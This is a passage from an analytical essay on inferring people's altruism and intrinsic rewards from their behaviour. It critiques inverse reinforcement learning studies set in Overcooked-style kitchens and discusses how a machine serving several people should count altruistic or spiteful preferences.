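We can find out what Ana's behaviour reveals by taking the logarithm of the softmax rule. Let $Q_A(s,a)$ be the value to her of taking action $a$ in state $s$, which includes what she gets now and the discounted value of the state she reaches next. This value takes the place of utility in the rule. If $\pi_A(a \mid s)$ is the probability that she takes the action, then $\sigma \log \pi_A(a \mid s)$ equals $Q_A(s,a) - V_A(s)$, where $V_A(s)$ is the value of being in the state. Written out in full, this is

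$$\sigma \log \pi_A(a \mid s) = r_A(s,a) + w_A\,\bar r_B(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_B(s' \mid s,a)\,V_A(s') - V_A(s)$$

Here $\bar r_B(s)$ is Ben's expected reward in state $s$ under his policy, and $P_B$ is the probability of reaching each next state when Ben is her partner. The observer knows the left side and has to work out the terms on the right.

Suppose Ben is selfish and we have only seen Ana work with him. We can then give her any other weight $\tilde w_A$ if we also change her intrinsic reward to

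$$\tilde r_A(s,a) = r_A(s,a) + (w_A - \tilde w_A)\,\bar r_B(s)$$

The first two terms of the equation still have the same sum, so Ana's policy doesn't change. Neither does Ben's, because he doesn't care what she wants. Any altruism weight therefore fits, however long we watch them.

For example, suppose Ben enjoys cooking and can expect a reward of 0.8 whenever he stands at the pot with a tomato. An altruistic Ana who gives Ben's reward a weight of 0.5 gets 0.4 when he does. A selfish Ana behaves the same way if she gets 0.4 from seeing someone about to fill the pot. So does a spiteful Ana with a weight of −0.5 if she gets 0.8 from seeing this, because she loses 0.4 from Ben's reward and is left with 0.4.

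Villin and Dimitrakakis don't work through this case, but it follows from their equation. We can do the same if Ben isn't selfish, by changing his intrinsic reward to cancel the change in hers. This fails only if his weight times her new weight is exactly 1. Limiting the size of intrinsic rewards may rule out some weights, but usually leaves more than one.

### Adding a partner who wants something else

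Now suppose Ana also works with Carla, who doesn't enjoy cooking but likes to deliver soups. If Ana is altruistic, she will no longer pass tomatoes just to please her partner, and will start clearing Carla's way to the delivery counter. If she simply likes to see the pot filled, she will keep passing tomatoes.

Observing Ana with different partners helps because the equation then requires a different change to her intrinsic reward for each partner. Replacing her weight of 0.5 with 0 meant adding 0.4 to her intrinsic reward when Ben stood at the pot. When Carla stands there with a tomato, Carla expects no reward from cooking it, so the same replacement means adding 0. Ana can't have both intrinsic rewards if what she wants for herself is the same with both partners.

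This last assumption is essential. If Ana enjoys filling the pot with Ben because he is good company, and not because she cares what he gets, the model will count her enjoyment as altruism. If we let her intrinsic reward depend on who her partner is, we again have a separate unknown for each situation, as with a separate envy parameter for every ultimatum game.

Changing partners also helps with potential shaping. Carla moves around the kitchen differently from Ben, so Ana's actions lead to different states, as they did in the kitchen with slippery tomatoes. A shaping term that cancels out with Ben usually won't cancel out with Carla.

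Villin and Dimitrakakis express how different the partners have to be as a condition on a matrix. Let $P_{B,a}$ be the table of chances of moving from each state to every other when Ana takes action $a$ and works with Ben, and let $P_{C,a}$ be the same table for Carla. If there are $|S|$ states and $m$ actions, the condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma P_{B,a_1} & I-\gamma P_{C,a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma P_{B,a_m} & I-\gamma P_{C,a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

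where $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for the value of each state with each partner. Its rank is the number of independent columns, which can never exceed $2|S|-1$, because adding the same constant to every state's value never affects what Ana does. If Ben and Carla behaved identically, the two halves of the matrix would be the same and the rank would be at most $|S|$.

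Their theorem covers $n$-player games with a pool of $n+1$ agents, each observed in two different groups. According to the theorem, we can identify every altruism weight exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if the rank condition holds for every agent's pair of groups. For two-player games, this means watching three cooks in all three possible pairs. In larger games, three groups can also be enough, because one group can give several agents their second set of partners.

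Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the condition is hard to check in practice. The kitchen in their experiment has 3,420 states and five actions, so the matrix has 17,100 rows and 6,840 columns and must have rank 6,839. An observer who has only estimated the cooks' policies can't be sure that the matrix has that rank.

### Choosing partners on purpose

An observer who can choose a partner's behaviour may learn more than one who waits for shifts to change. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi study games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds, in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026). The follower's softmax choice depends only on each option's average reward, given how often the leader takes each action. If the leader always uses the same policy, the observer learns nothing about the rewards behind that average.

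Suppose a ranger spends half of her time in the north of a park and half in the south. One poacher gets 4 from hunting in the north when she is away and 0 when she is there. Another gets 2 in the north wherever she is, because he doesn't fear being caught. Both get 1 in the south. The north is worth an average of 2 to each of them, so both hunt there and behave identically. But if the ranger moves to the north permanently, the first poacher will prefer the south and the second will stay in the north.

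Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of data from one fixed leader policy is enough to choose a good policy for the leader. They avoid this by having the leader pick the policies that reveal the most about the follower. The loss from choosing a policy using the estimated reward then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations, so quadrupling the observations about halves the loss. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

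Villin and Dimitrakakis don't study altruism, but a manager who wanted to know whether Ana is altruistic could use the same idea by pairing her with colleagues who want very different things, instead of with two who both like to cook. They leave the choice of informative groups to later work.

### A counterexample to the theorem

The rank condition is about how partners behave. To learn whether Ana cares about their welfare, we also need their welfare to vary.

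Suppose three cooks work in pairs with an oven that is either cold or hot. At each step, each cook chooses whether to add wood. A cold oven heats up only if both cooks add wood, and a hot oven stays hot if at least one of them does. Ana gets an intrinsic reward of 1 for every step in which the oven is hot. Ben's and Carla's intrinsic rewards are constant, but Ben has a positive altruism weight and Carla a negative one. When paired with Ana, Ben therefore adds wood more than half of the time, and Carla less than half.

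With two states, the rank condition requires a rank of 3, and all three cooks meet it. But nothing Ana does makes Ben or Carla better or worse off, so her altruism weight only adds a constant to her reward. All three pairs behave the same way whether that weight is 5, 0 or −5. The rank condition alone is therefore not enough to determine her weight, and the theorem is false as stated.

The published proof, which is in the appendix to an earlier version that Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) released under the same title, doesn't include a condition that excludes this case. They argue that her partners' expected rewards make the effect of changing Ana's weight vary between states, so that it "cannot be constant", but they never require the partners' rewards to vary.

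The proof has another gap. It rules out offsetting a change in Ana's weight by adjusting only the values she places on states, only her intrinsic reward or only her partners' intrinsic rewards. This doesn't justify the conclusion that no combination can work, because two adjustments may be enough together when neither is enough alone. That happened when Ben wasn't selfish and we had to change both his reward and Ana's.

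The theorem may still be close to right. When partners' rewards vary a lot, and differently for each partner, a change in Ana's weight would have to satisfy many more equations than there are unknowns, which should rarely be possible. But a correct theorem would need a condition on the partners' rewards as well as on their behaviour.

The rank condition excludes games without future consequences. If Ana's action doesn't affect the next state, it can't affect what Ben gets, because his intrinsic reward depends only on the state and his own action. Her weight then adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it has no effect on what she does. Even a gift in a dictator game needs two steps in this model. The giver acts, and the stranger is then in a state where he has more money.

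### A common unit

Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that every agent has the same amount of noise. Without this assumption, the altruism weights of two people are not identified.

Suppose Ana has an altruism weight of 0.5 and Ben has one of 0.2. If we double Ben's intrinsic rewards and his noise, change Ana's weight to 0.25 and change Ben's to 0.4, both cooks behave exactly as before. Ana puts half as much weight on Ben's reward, but that reward is twice as large, so her total reward is unchanged. Ben's total reward doubles, because his own reward and the weight he puts on Ana's have both doubled. But his noise has doubled too, so he makes the same choices. Ben is now more altruistic than Ana, although he was less altruistic before the change.

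More generally, we can multiply Ben's rewards and noise by any positive number $c$ without changing behaviour, if we also divide Ana's weight by $c$ and multiply Ben's weight by $c$. We can therefore infer at most the product of the two weights from behaviour, which is 0.1 in both cases. This isn't in the paper, but it follows from the model. If all agents have the same noise, we can't rescale one agent without rescaling the others, so the weights become comparable.

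The unit of welfare is then, in effect, the amount of noise. If Ben chooses more consistently than Ana, the model concludes that he cares more about the outcome, though he may just be more careful. Economists who measure altruism in money have a unit that doesn't depend on how careful people are. (Whether either unit is a fair way to compare people's welfare is an ethical question.)

A third cook can also fix the unit, even if everyone's noise differs. If we doubled Carla's rewards, we would have to halve the weight Ana puts on her but not the weight Ana puts on Ben, and in this model the two weights must be equal. If Ana can care more about some colleagues than others, we can't tell whether she cares twice as much about Carla as about Ben or whether the same things matter twice as much to Carla as to Ben.

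### Estimating weights from simulated play

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two Bayesian methods for estimating the weights and intrinsic rewards. Both start from a prior, a judgement of how plausible each set of values is before seeing the data, and update it with what the agents do.

The direct method computes the equilibrium implied by each candidate set of rewards and weights, then calculates how likely the observed actions would be in that equilibrium. Computing so many equilibria is slow, and took about an hour and three-quarters in the researchers' main test.

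The other method first estimates the agents' policies from their actions. It then looks for rewards and weights under which each agent's policy is close to a sensible response to the others' policies. This closeness can be measured by how much an agent could gain by changing her policy, or by the distance between her policy and her softmax response. The second measure worked better, and with it the method took about six and a half minutes.

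Villin and Dimitrakakis's claim that their policy-based method doesn't assume a model of behaviour is only partly true. The method allows agents to depart from equilibrium, but it assigns lower probability to rewards that would require larger departures. It would still give wrong results for an agent who systematically does the opposite of what she wants, as would any method that assumes people are roughly rational. Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that their measures may not capture the mistakes people actually make.

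They first tested the methods on randomly generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four simulated agents played in all four possible groups of three. Each agent's altruism weight came from anywhere between −5 and 5, and its intrinsic reward was 1 for a random set of actions in particular states and 0 for everything else. The methods received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either all from one group or divided equally among the four. The errors below are averages over ten repetitions, on a scale where 1 is the error expected from random guessing:

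| Method | Error in altruism weights, four groups | Error, one group |
|---|---|---|
| Policies first, distance from softmax response | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Policies first, gain from changing policy | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |

For the best method, observing the agents in several groups reduced the error in the altruism weights by a factor of about 15 and the error in the intrinsic rewards by about 7, with the same total amount of data. Two earlier methods, which used only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313 for the weights. The first was barely better than guessing, and the second was much worse than guessing.

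The direct method's error with one group was only 0.059, which is surprising because the method should not be able to find the right altruism weight if any weight fits a single group's behaviour. The prior probably explains this. To explain the same behaviour with the wrong weight, we have to add a term to the agent's intrinsic reward wherever its partners can expect to gain something. The method may reject the resulting reward because it is outside the permitted range from 0 to 1, or because it is improbable under the prior. The direct method also used a much tighter prior on intrinsic rewards than the other method did.

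Further tests by Villin and Dimitrakakis support this explanation. When they used a prior that treated almost all rewards as equally plausible, estimates of intrinsic rewards became no better than random guessing. Both methods also had trouble when the prior was too tight. Some of the accuracy in the table therefore comes from the prior rather than observed behaviour, and we don't have an equally good prior for what real people want.

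The errors are also large compared with the differences among people. If random guessing means picking any weight between −5 and 5 with equal probability, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6. This is small compared with the range of weights in the simulation, but even the strong altruists in Bruhin and colleagues' study had weights below 0.9. A method that is typically off by 0.6 could not reliably tell them from the moderate altruists.

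In another set of games with four players and six agents, estimates of the weights were again poor with a single group and much better with five. Adding more groups didn't always improve them further, because the total amount of data was fixed and each group then had fewer recordings.

### A kinder partner that did harm

The second experiment used a simulated kitchen based on the video game Overcooked, in which players fetch tomatoes, cook soup and deliver it. Two of the three chefs worked at a time. One chef got a reward for delivering, one for cooking and one for both. All three were slightly spiteful or selfish, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0. They could help their partner by passing ingredients or harm them by blocking the pot.

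Villin and Dimitrakakis gave each method 1,000 recordings, either all from one pair or divided among the three pairs. They then replaced one chef in a pair with an AI partner. This partner pursued the estimated intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, plus a chosen altruism weight times the estimated intrinsic reward of the other chef. They varied the weight from −8 to 8 to see whether a higher weight made the partner more helpful. The remaining chef pursued only his own true reward. For comparison, they computed how well he would have done with a partner given everyone's true rewards.

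With data from all three pairs, the best method's AI partner affected the chef in nearly the same way as the fully informed partner did at every altruism weight. The error in how well the chef did was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the same method had data from only one pair. A partner based on an earlier method, also with data from one pair, had an error of 0.450. Raising this last partner's altruism weight didn't make the chef better off, and sometimes made him worse off.

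This can happen because an altruistic partner promotes what it believes the other person wants. Suppose the partner sees a chef standing at the pot and concludes that he likes standing there, when he really likes delivering soups. At a weight of 0 it ignores him, but at a weight of 8 it may do everything it can to keep him at the pot, so a higher weight makes the mistake more harmful. Skalse and Abate's guarantee for an unchanged environment doesn't apply here, because a new partner changes what the chef's actions lead to.

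Villin and Dimitrakakis didn't adapt the earlier method to use more than one pair, so comparing it with theirs doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from using several. Their own method gives better evidence, because its error fell from 0.330 to 0.025 when it used all three pairs.

The kitchen experiment also tests the estimated intrinsic rewards better than the estimated altruism weights, because the AI partner used a weight that the researchers chose and didn't need an estimate of the chefs' altruism. The best method's error for the chefs' weights was 0.008. If this is again relative to guesses between −5 and 5, the typical miss was at least 0.25, as large as the whole range from which the chefs' weights came. Assuming that every chef was selfish would then have given a smaller error.

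The researchers simulated all the behaviour in both experiments using the model that their methods assume, with linear altruism, equal noise, full knowledge of what others want and an exact quantal response equilibrium. They also gave the methods the rules for how actions lead to new states. The results show that the methods can recover altruism and intrinsic rewards fairly well under these conditions.

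A real cook could break these assumptions in ways that look like altruism or spite. Ana might block Ben's way because he blocked hers yesterday, or fail to help Carla because she doesn't know that Carla likes to deliver soups. She might help whichever partner has had less success that day, out of a concern for equality. The model would still give her a single altruism weight, and observations of her with more partners wouldn't correct the error, because the inference would rest on the same wrong assumptions for each of them.

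## Learning altruism from people playing an online game

Researchers have also inferred rewards from the behaviour of real people cooking in a simulated kitchen. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 300 adults in the United States (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) and trained an artificial agent on each group's play. They wanted to know whether a machine could learn a community's values by observation, as a child does, instead of following one moral code for everybody. They expected the Latino participants to help more, because earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivistic on average.

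### Onions on a bridge

In this version of Overcooked, two cooks work in separate halves of a kitchen. A soup needs three onions and earns the cook who delivers it 10 points. The cook on the left has onions close to her stove, while the cook on the right has to walk further to reach them. The left cook can put an onion on a bridge between the two halves for the other to take, but this uses time she could have spent on her own soups. A round lasts 60 seconds, and both scores stay on the screen.

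Each participant played on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. They did not know that a computer program controlled the other cook. When the program played on the right, it called for help every time it passed the bridge empty-handed, and an exclamation mark appeared there. In the second round, it passed onions to half of the participants, chosen at random, and never to the rest.

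In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and White participants 0.14, a significant difference ($p < 0.001$). An earlier version of the paper, *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), puts the gap at 0.40 standard deviations. It also reports that gender, age, ethnicity and politics together explain only 8% of the variation in sharing, so a player's group is a poor predictor of how much she will share. In the third round, the gap was no longer significant, and participants who had received help in the second round shared about twice as much as they had in the first. The other participants' sharing hardly changed.

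Men made up 48% of the Latino group and 22% of the White group. Oliveira and colleagues say that men shared about 10% more than women and that this effect was twice the size of the one between the cultural groups, but these two claims are hard to reconcile. If the gender effect was twice the raw gap between the groups, or 0.2 onions per soup, the different mix of men and women would account for about half of that gap. A significant difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for gender. But they trained the agents on each group's play without adjusting for gender, so an agent that learned from the Latino participants also learned from a group with a higher proportion of men.

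### From onions to rewards

The researchers cut the first round into short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when she put it in her pot or on the bridge. They removed the moments when she stood still, though these pauses might have shown hesitation. This left 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended at the bridge.

Each soup takes three onions, so 476 shared onions and 2,482 cooked ones work out to nearly 0.6 shared onions per soup, about three times the average participant's figure. A few people who mostly shared could explain the difference, because each would supply many traces but count only once in the average. If so, the agents learned more from them than from a typical player.

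Eighteen numbers describe each moment of play. Most give the player's position and the direction she is facing. The others record whether an onion is on the bridge, in her pot, in her hand or in the other cook's hand. A small neural network turns the 18 numbers into a reward. The algorithm, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, computes how an agent pursuing that reward would play and compares how often the agent and the people reach each state. It then adjusts the network to reduce the difference and repeats the process.

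Oliveira and colleagues compared the agents by dividing the average learned reward along a route to the bridge by the average along a route to the pot. This ratio was higher for the agent trained on Latino participants. Both agents' ratios fell between those of an agent trained only on sharing traces and an agent trained only on cooking traces. These results mainly confirm that the training worked, because the algorithm adjusts the reward until the agent plays like the group it was trained on. The researchers accept that copying the players directly would also have reproduced each group's average behaviour.

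They think the advantage of learning a reward is that it can be used in other settings. They first applied the learned rewards to six new kitchens, where sharing took fewer steps than cooking, more steps or about the same number. The agent trained on data from Latino participants had the higher ratio in all six. They only compared the agents with each other, so we don't know whether people would have behaved the same way in these kitchens.

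The second test, which was not in the 2023 version, used money instead of onions. An agent with an irregular salary and unpredictable expenses decides at every step whether to give 1 unit to a poorer agent. The first agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it has money and a penalty of 1 when it runs out. When the poorer agent has money, the first agent gets a further 0.27 if it learned from Latino participants and 0.08 if it learned from White participants. The algorithm had given these two values to the other cook holding an onion. The researchers decided by hand that the other cook holding an onion should correspond to the other agent having money, and that onions in one's own pot should correspond to having money oneself.

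The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often, but this was more or less settled once the researchers had carried over the values 0.27 for that agent and 0.08 for the other. Running out of money for one step reduces either agent's reward by 2 units, the lost 1 plus the penalty. Suppose a donation keeps the poorer agent in money for one more step. If we ignore the delay, the agent with 0.27 donates when the chance that this will later leave it without money for a step is below 13.5%, and the agent with 0.08 donates when that chance is below 4%.

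The two numbers are also hard to interpret as concern for the other cook, because a trace ends when the player lets go of the onion, before the other cook can pick it up. The value placed on seeing him with an onion must therefore come from onions he already had, from earlier gifts or his own store.

### What else could put an onion on the bridge

The University of Washington (2025) presented the study as a sign that AI could learn cultural values by observing people. The algorithm certainly learned that one group went to the bridge more often. But none of the 18 numbers records either cook's score, so the learned reward contains no altruism weight as defined earlier, and several motives could have led to the same traces:

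| Why a player might share | A condition that would remove or reveal this motive |
|---|---|
| She follows a norm of answering calls for help | The other cook also calls when his pot is visibly full. Someone who cares about his score ignores these calls |
| She hopes he will repay her after they swap sides | The researchers announce that nobody will swap sides or meet the same partner again |
| She doesn't mind losing points | The researchers pay her for each soup |
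| She cooks slowly, so one onion is a larger gift per soup | Each player first cooks alone, and the researchers compare players of equal speed |
| She thinks the researchers want her to share | They tell some players that they expect sharing and others that they expect none, and measure the difference |
| She dislikes being ahead | The other cook starts with a lead of 50 points |

A motive can explain the gap between the groups only if it is stronger in one group than in the other, or at least affects that group's behaviour more. A difference in skill could also produce the gap, even if both groups were equally generous. If two players each share one onion, but one delivers four soups and the other delivers two, the slower player appears twice as altruistic.

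Hope of repayment is also hard to rule out as a motive, since sharing doubled among people who had received help. But that increase came later, so it can't explain the gap between the groups in the first round. Hope of repayment could explain that gap only if one group expected more from a stranger at the start, and Oliveira and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about the other cook. Some may have guessed that the cook was a program, in which case even an altruist had no reason to help.

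It is also uncertain how much of a sacrifice helping was. Everyone received $2 for about ten minutes, however many soups they delivered, so a player who put an onion on the bridge gave up only points. A player who cares half as much about her points helps as readily as one who cares twice as much about the other cook. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the flat payment may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

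### A player who missed the call

Even without these other motives, the observer has to assume some rule for how people choose. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in this rule are harmless. Their strict standard requires the learned reward to rank every possible way of playing in the same order as the true reward, while their looser one requires only that the two rewards agree about which ways of playing are best.

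If the observer assumes the softmax rule, the only mistake the strict standard allows is getting the amount of noise wrong. The same is true of the maximum causal entropy rule, a close relative of the one behind Oliveira and colleagues' algorithm. For softmax, the looser standard allows people to depart from the rule in any way, provided that in every situation they take the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally. If the observer assumes that people always play perfectly, no mistake is allowed.

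None of these rules guarantees even the looser standard if the observer is wrong about how actions lead to outcomes or how much people discount the future. Skalse and Abate find the result about discounting surprising, because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. In 2023 they presumed that small mistakes of this kind would do little damage, but they later showed that the damage can be large.

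Suppose Ana would rather help than cook whenever she notices the other cook's call, and she helps after 60% of the calls she notices. She is busy with her own stove, so she notices only one call in four. When she misses a call, she cooks. She therefore helps after 15% of all calls.

An observer who assumes that she sees every call, and treats each one as a single softmax choice, will conclude that sharing is worth $1.7\sigma$ less to her than cooking. It is actually worth $0.4\sigma$ more, and watching her for more rounds would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer. If she had noticed 90% of the calls, she would have shared after 54% of them, and the observer would have correctly inferred that she prefers sharing but underestimated how much. The inferred preference reverses when she notices fewer than five calls in six, because she then cooks more often than she shares,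 even though she prefers sharing.

Two groups that care equally could differ in the same way if one had more practice with video games. Its members might have more attention to spare for the bridge, and the algorithm would record this as a higher reward for helping. To rule this out, the researchers could pause the game at each call until the player clicks to confirm she has seen it.

More accurate models of behaviour help. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. They also cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a mistake about which options a person had can be catastrophic.

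### Good predictions from the wrong values

Checking how well the learned reward predicts behaviour may not catch such mistakes, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 of those days. Another observer, who understands that she has a goal but is slightly wrong about how the work leads to it, may predict her less accurately.

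The kitchen has the same problem. An observer who assumes that nobody cares about the other cook will predict that players put every onion in their own pot, and will be right about 84% of the traces. Only the other 16% can count against this assumption, and altruism, norms and hope of repayment would all lead players to put some onions on the bridge. Oliveira and colleagues judged their learned rewards by how closely the agent's movements matched people's, which also can't be used to tell these motives apart.

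Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that someone who understands a person's goals should also predict the details of her behaviour better. They think this is reasonable, but point out that language models built on grammar had predicted text less well than simpler models that ignored grammar. In their own simulation, Alice cares about a tedious task but puts it off until the last of nine days. After six days, an algorithm that allows for noise but not procrastination is very confident that she doesn't care about the task. An algorithm that allows for both never becomes confident of this.

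Missing information has a similar effect. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes she knew the opening hours will infer she wanted a walk. Ana's missed calls lead to the same kind of error, because the observer infers that she didn't want something when she just didn't know about it.

### When copying is enough

As Skalse and Abate point out, none of this matters much if the aim is only to imitate people. A program that takes over the left side of the same kitchen and shares as often as the group does will seem familiar to the group's members, whether they share out of concern, custom or hope of repayment. I think this is a good defence of the method if a machine only has to fit in and the situation stays much the same.

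It does less to justify using the learned reward in new situations, which Oliveira and colleagues give as the main advantage over copying people's behaviour. According to Skalse and Abate, a learned reward that gets the best ways of playing right still does so if only the starting position changes. But none of the standard rules guarantees this once actions lead to different outcomes, as happened when Oliveira and colleagues moved the onions and counters. Their reward is built from only 18 numbers, so it may transfer better than this worst case suggests. To find out, they would need to watch people cook in the new kitchens.

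Moving from points to money is a bigger step. A player who shared because someone called may give nothing unprompted. One who hoped for repayment has no reason to give to someone who can't repay, and one who didn't care about points may care about her savings. Oliveira and colleagues suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game, and say that the AI would be culturally misaligned if people behaved differently from the agents. They also mention that Maasai men in East Africa played the trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition.

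Copying also falls short when people don't want what their behaviour suggests. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. An observer who thinks Bob values smoking would predict his behaviour well in many situations, but a machine meant to help him should not offer him cigarettes. Bob's behaviour alone can't show which of his actions are mistakes, which is an instance of a general result that Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

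Ana has a similar problem with a machine that cooks on her behalf. The machine reads the state of the kitchen directly, so it registers every call, but it ignores most of them because it learned from Ana, who didn't hear them. She would want it to help more often than she did. Steinhardt and Evans mention proposals to rely on the choices people make after reflection. The researchers could show Ana a replay with the missed calls marked and ask what she would have done, but she might think they want to hear that she would have helped, and say so for that reason.

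## A machine that serves several people: which learned preferences count

A machine that cooks only for Ana can act on whatever it learns about her preferences, but one that serves several people also has to combine what they want, usually by adding up their utilities. Russell's slides *Provably Beneficial AI* support this with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If people agree about how likely different futures are, any policy that leaves no way to help one person without hurting another maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. But the utility a machine learns from someone's behaviour includes that person's concern for others, and adding up such utilities has odd results.

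### Bob counts one and a half times

Suppose a machine serves Alice and Bob and knows their preferences perfectly. Let $a$ and $b$ be their own welfare, in a common unit that the machine has to assume. Bob's utility is $b$. Alice is an altruist, with utility $a + 0.5b$. The machine therefore maximises

$$(a + 0.5b) + b = a + 1.5b$$

If the machine can give 12 units of welfare to Alice or 10 to Bob, it chooses Bob, because his 10 units plus the 5 they are worth to Alice make 15. If Alice were selfish, it would choose her, because 12 is more than 10. Her concern for Bob therefore leaves her worse off even by her own altruistic standard, since she gets a benefit she values at 5 instead of 12.

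Now suppose Alice is spiteful, with utility $a - 0.5b$. The sum of their utilities is $a + 0.5b$, so Bob's welfare counts half as much as hers. If the machine can give either 6 units to Alice or 10 to Bob, it gives Alice the 6, although it would give Bob the 10 if she were selfish.

This happens even if Alice's weights add up to 1, like Bob's, instead of 1.5. Scaling her utility down to $\tfrac{2}{3}a + \tfrac{1}{3}b$ makes things worse for her, because Bob's welfare then counts twice as much as hers.

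If Alice knows how the machine works, she has a reason to hide her concern for Bob or even to feign spite, because the machine serves him too. In a game described in Russell's slides, by contrast, a woman teaches a robot her preferences honestly because it works only for her. She values a staple at 51 cents and a paperclip at 49. Working alone, she would make two staples, but if she did that here, the robot would make 90 more, for a total value of $46.92. She makes one of each instead, which costs her 2 cents and leads the robot to make 50 of each, for a total value of $51.

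### Leaving out part of what people want

Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, proposed to count people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the right state of mind to choose. He then excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they pass this test. He thought that our duties to others rest on goodwill, and that goodwill towards Alice can't oblige anyone to help her hurt Bob. (He notes that another utilitarian, J. J. C. Smart, disagreed.)

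In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) defends such exclusions with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A government can make a poor man better off at a rich man's expense by redistributing money, or by letting the poor man torture the rich man for pleasure. If both policies lead to the same utilities, they are equally good under a theory based only on utilities.

According to Chang, the philosopher R. M. Hare accepted that a strong enough hatred could in principle outweigh its victims' suffering, but replied that nobody's hatred is that strong. Chang answers that many people's weaker hatreds can add up to the same effect. In our example, if $n$ people each have an altruism weight of −0.01 towards Bob, his welfare gets a total weight of $1 - 0.01n$. With more than 100 such people, this weight is negative, and the machine would harm Bob even if nobody else's own welfare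 rose.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, his 1977 book *Taking Rights Seriously* distinguishes personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin would ignore external preferences to avoid double counting, which would leave out Alice's altruism as well as her spite. Harsanyi's 1992 *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* also excluded all external preferences from social utility, but kept them in a person's own utility.

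The economist Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore altruistic or malicious concern for others when it makes people's preferences diverge from their own welfare. He would presumably still count the pleasure Alice takes in Bob's good fortune. A machine would then have to separate her pleasure from her concern, which is about as hard as separating warm glow from altruism.

For machines, Russell's slides suggest that we "zero out negative-altruism preferences" and give sadism, pride and envy as examples. Like Harsanyi's proposal of 1977, this keeps altruism. The proposals lead to different sums:

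| What the machine counts | Altruistic Alice | Spiteful Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | $a + 1.5b$ | $a + 0.5b$ |
| Everything except ill will | $a + 1.5b$ | $a + b$ |
| Personal preferences only | $a + b$ | $a + b$ |

Zeroing out negative altruism therefore protects Bob from Alice's spite but doesn't protect Alice from the cost of her own generosity.

### The case for counting concern

Hare points out in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism* that a fully informed and clear-headed person may want above all that his children don't starve after his death. Hare also thinks that frustrating such a desire harms the man's interests, even if he never finds out. A machine that ignores external preferences would ignore what this father wants most.

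The machine already counts the children's hunger through their own utilities only if it serves the children too. If Alice cares about people it doesn't serve, deleting her concern leaves them with no weight at all. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that small children and animals may need others to represent them because we can't easily ask what they want. A wish for justice causes a similar problem. Wanting strangers to have fair trials is a preference about what other people get, so it falls under Dworkin's definition just as wanting to deny them fair trials does.

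Ignoring concern for others can also lead a machine to refuse something that everyone wants. Suppose Alice and Carla both have an altruism weight of 0.6 towards Bob. The machine can organise a collection that costs each of them 11 units of welfare and gives Bob 20. Alice's and Carla's utilities each rise by 1 ($0.6 \times 20 - 11$), and Bob's rises by 20, so all three are in favour. A machine that counts only each person's own welfare adds −11, −11 and 20, gets −2 and refuses.

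Economists call this a violation of the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred outcome is better. Chang proposes giving unanimous preferences priority and applying the exclusions only when people disagree. The machine would then organise the collection. But if a fourth person stood to lose a penny from the collection and objected, the exclusions would apply again and the machine would not organise it. Chang concedes that rules like his break some conditions that theorists often impose, but considers those conditions too strict.

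Excluding only ill will also has a drawback. Harsanyi's list includes resentment, and some resentment is a response to real wrongs. Someone who rejects an offer of 2 pounds out of 10 may be envious or malicious, but she may also be objecting to unfair treatment. In that case, a machine that classifies her rejection as ill will excludes a complaint about justice.

### Deleting envy has no unique result

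These proposals all require a machine to divide Alice's learned utility into parts and keep only some of them. Her behaviour may not show where to divide it. When utility is linear and she has less than Bob, her envy and altruism combine into a single weight on his money, as they did with the passive stranger earlier.

The four descriptions of Alice below predict the same choices between her own money and Bob's. In each, when she has less than Bob, she values a pound for him at 9 pence of her own. The last column shows what that value would be if the machine deleted her envy.

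| Weight on own money | Altruism | Envy | Guilt | Bob's pound without envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 9p |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 20p |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 50p |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 71p |

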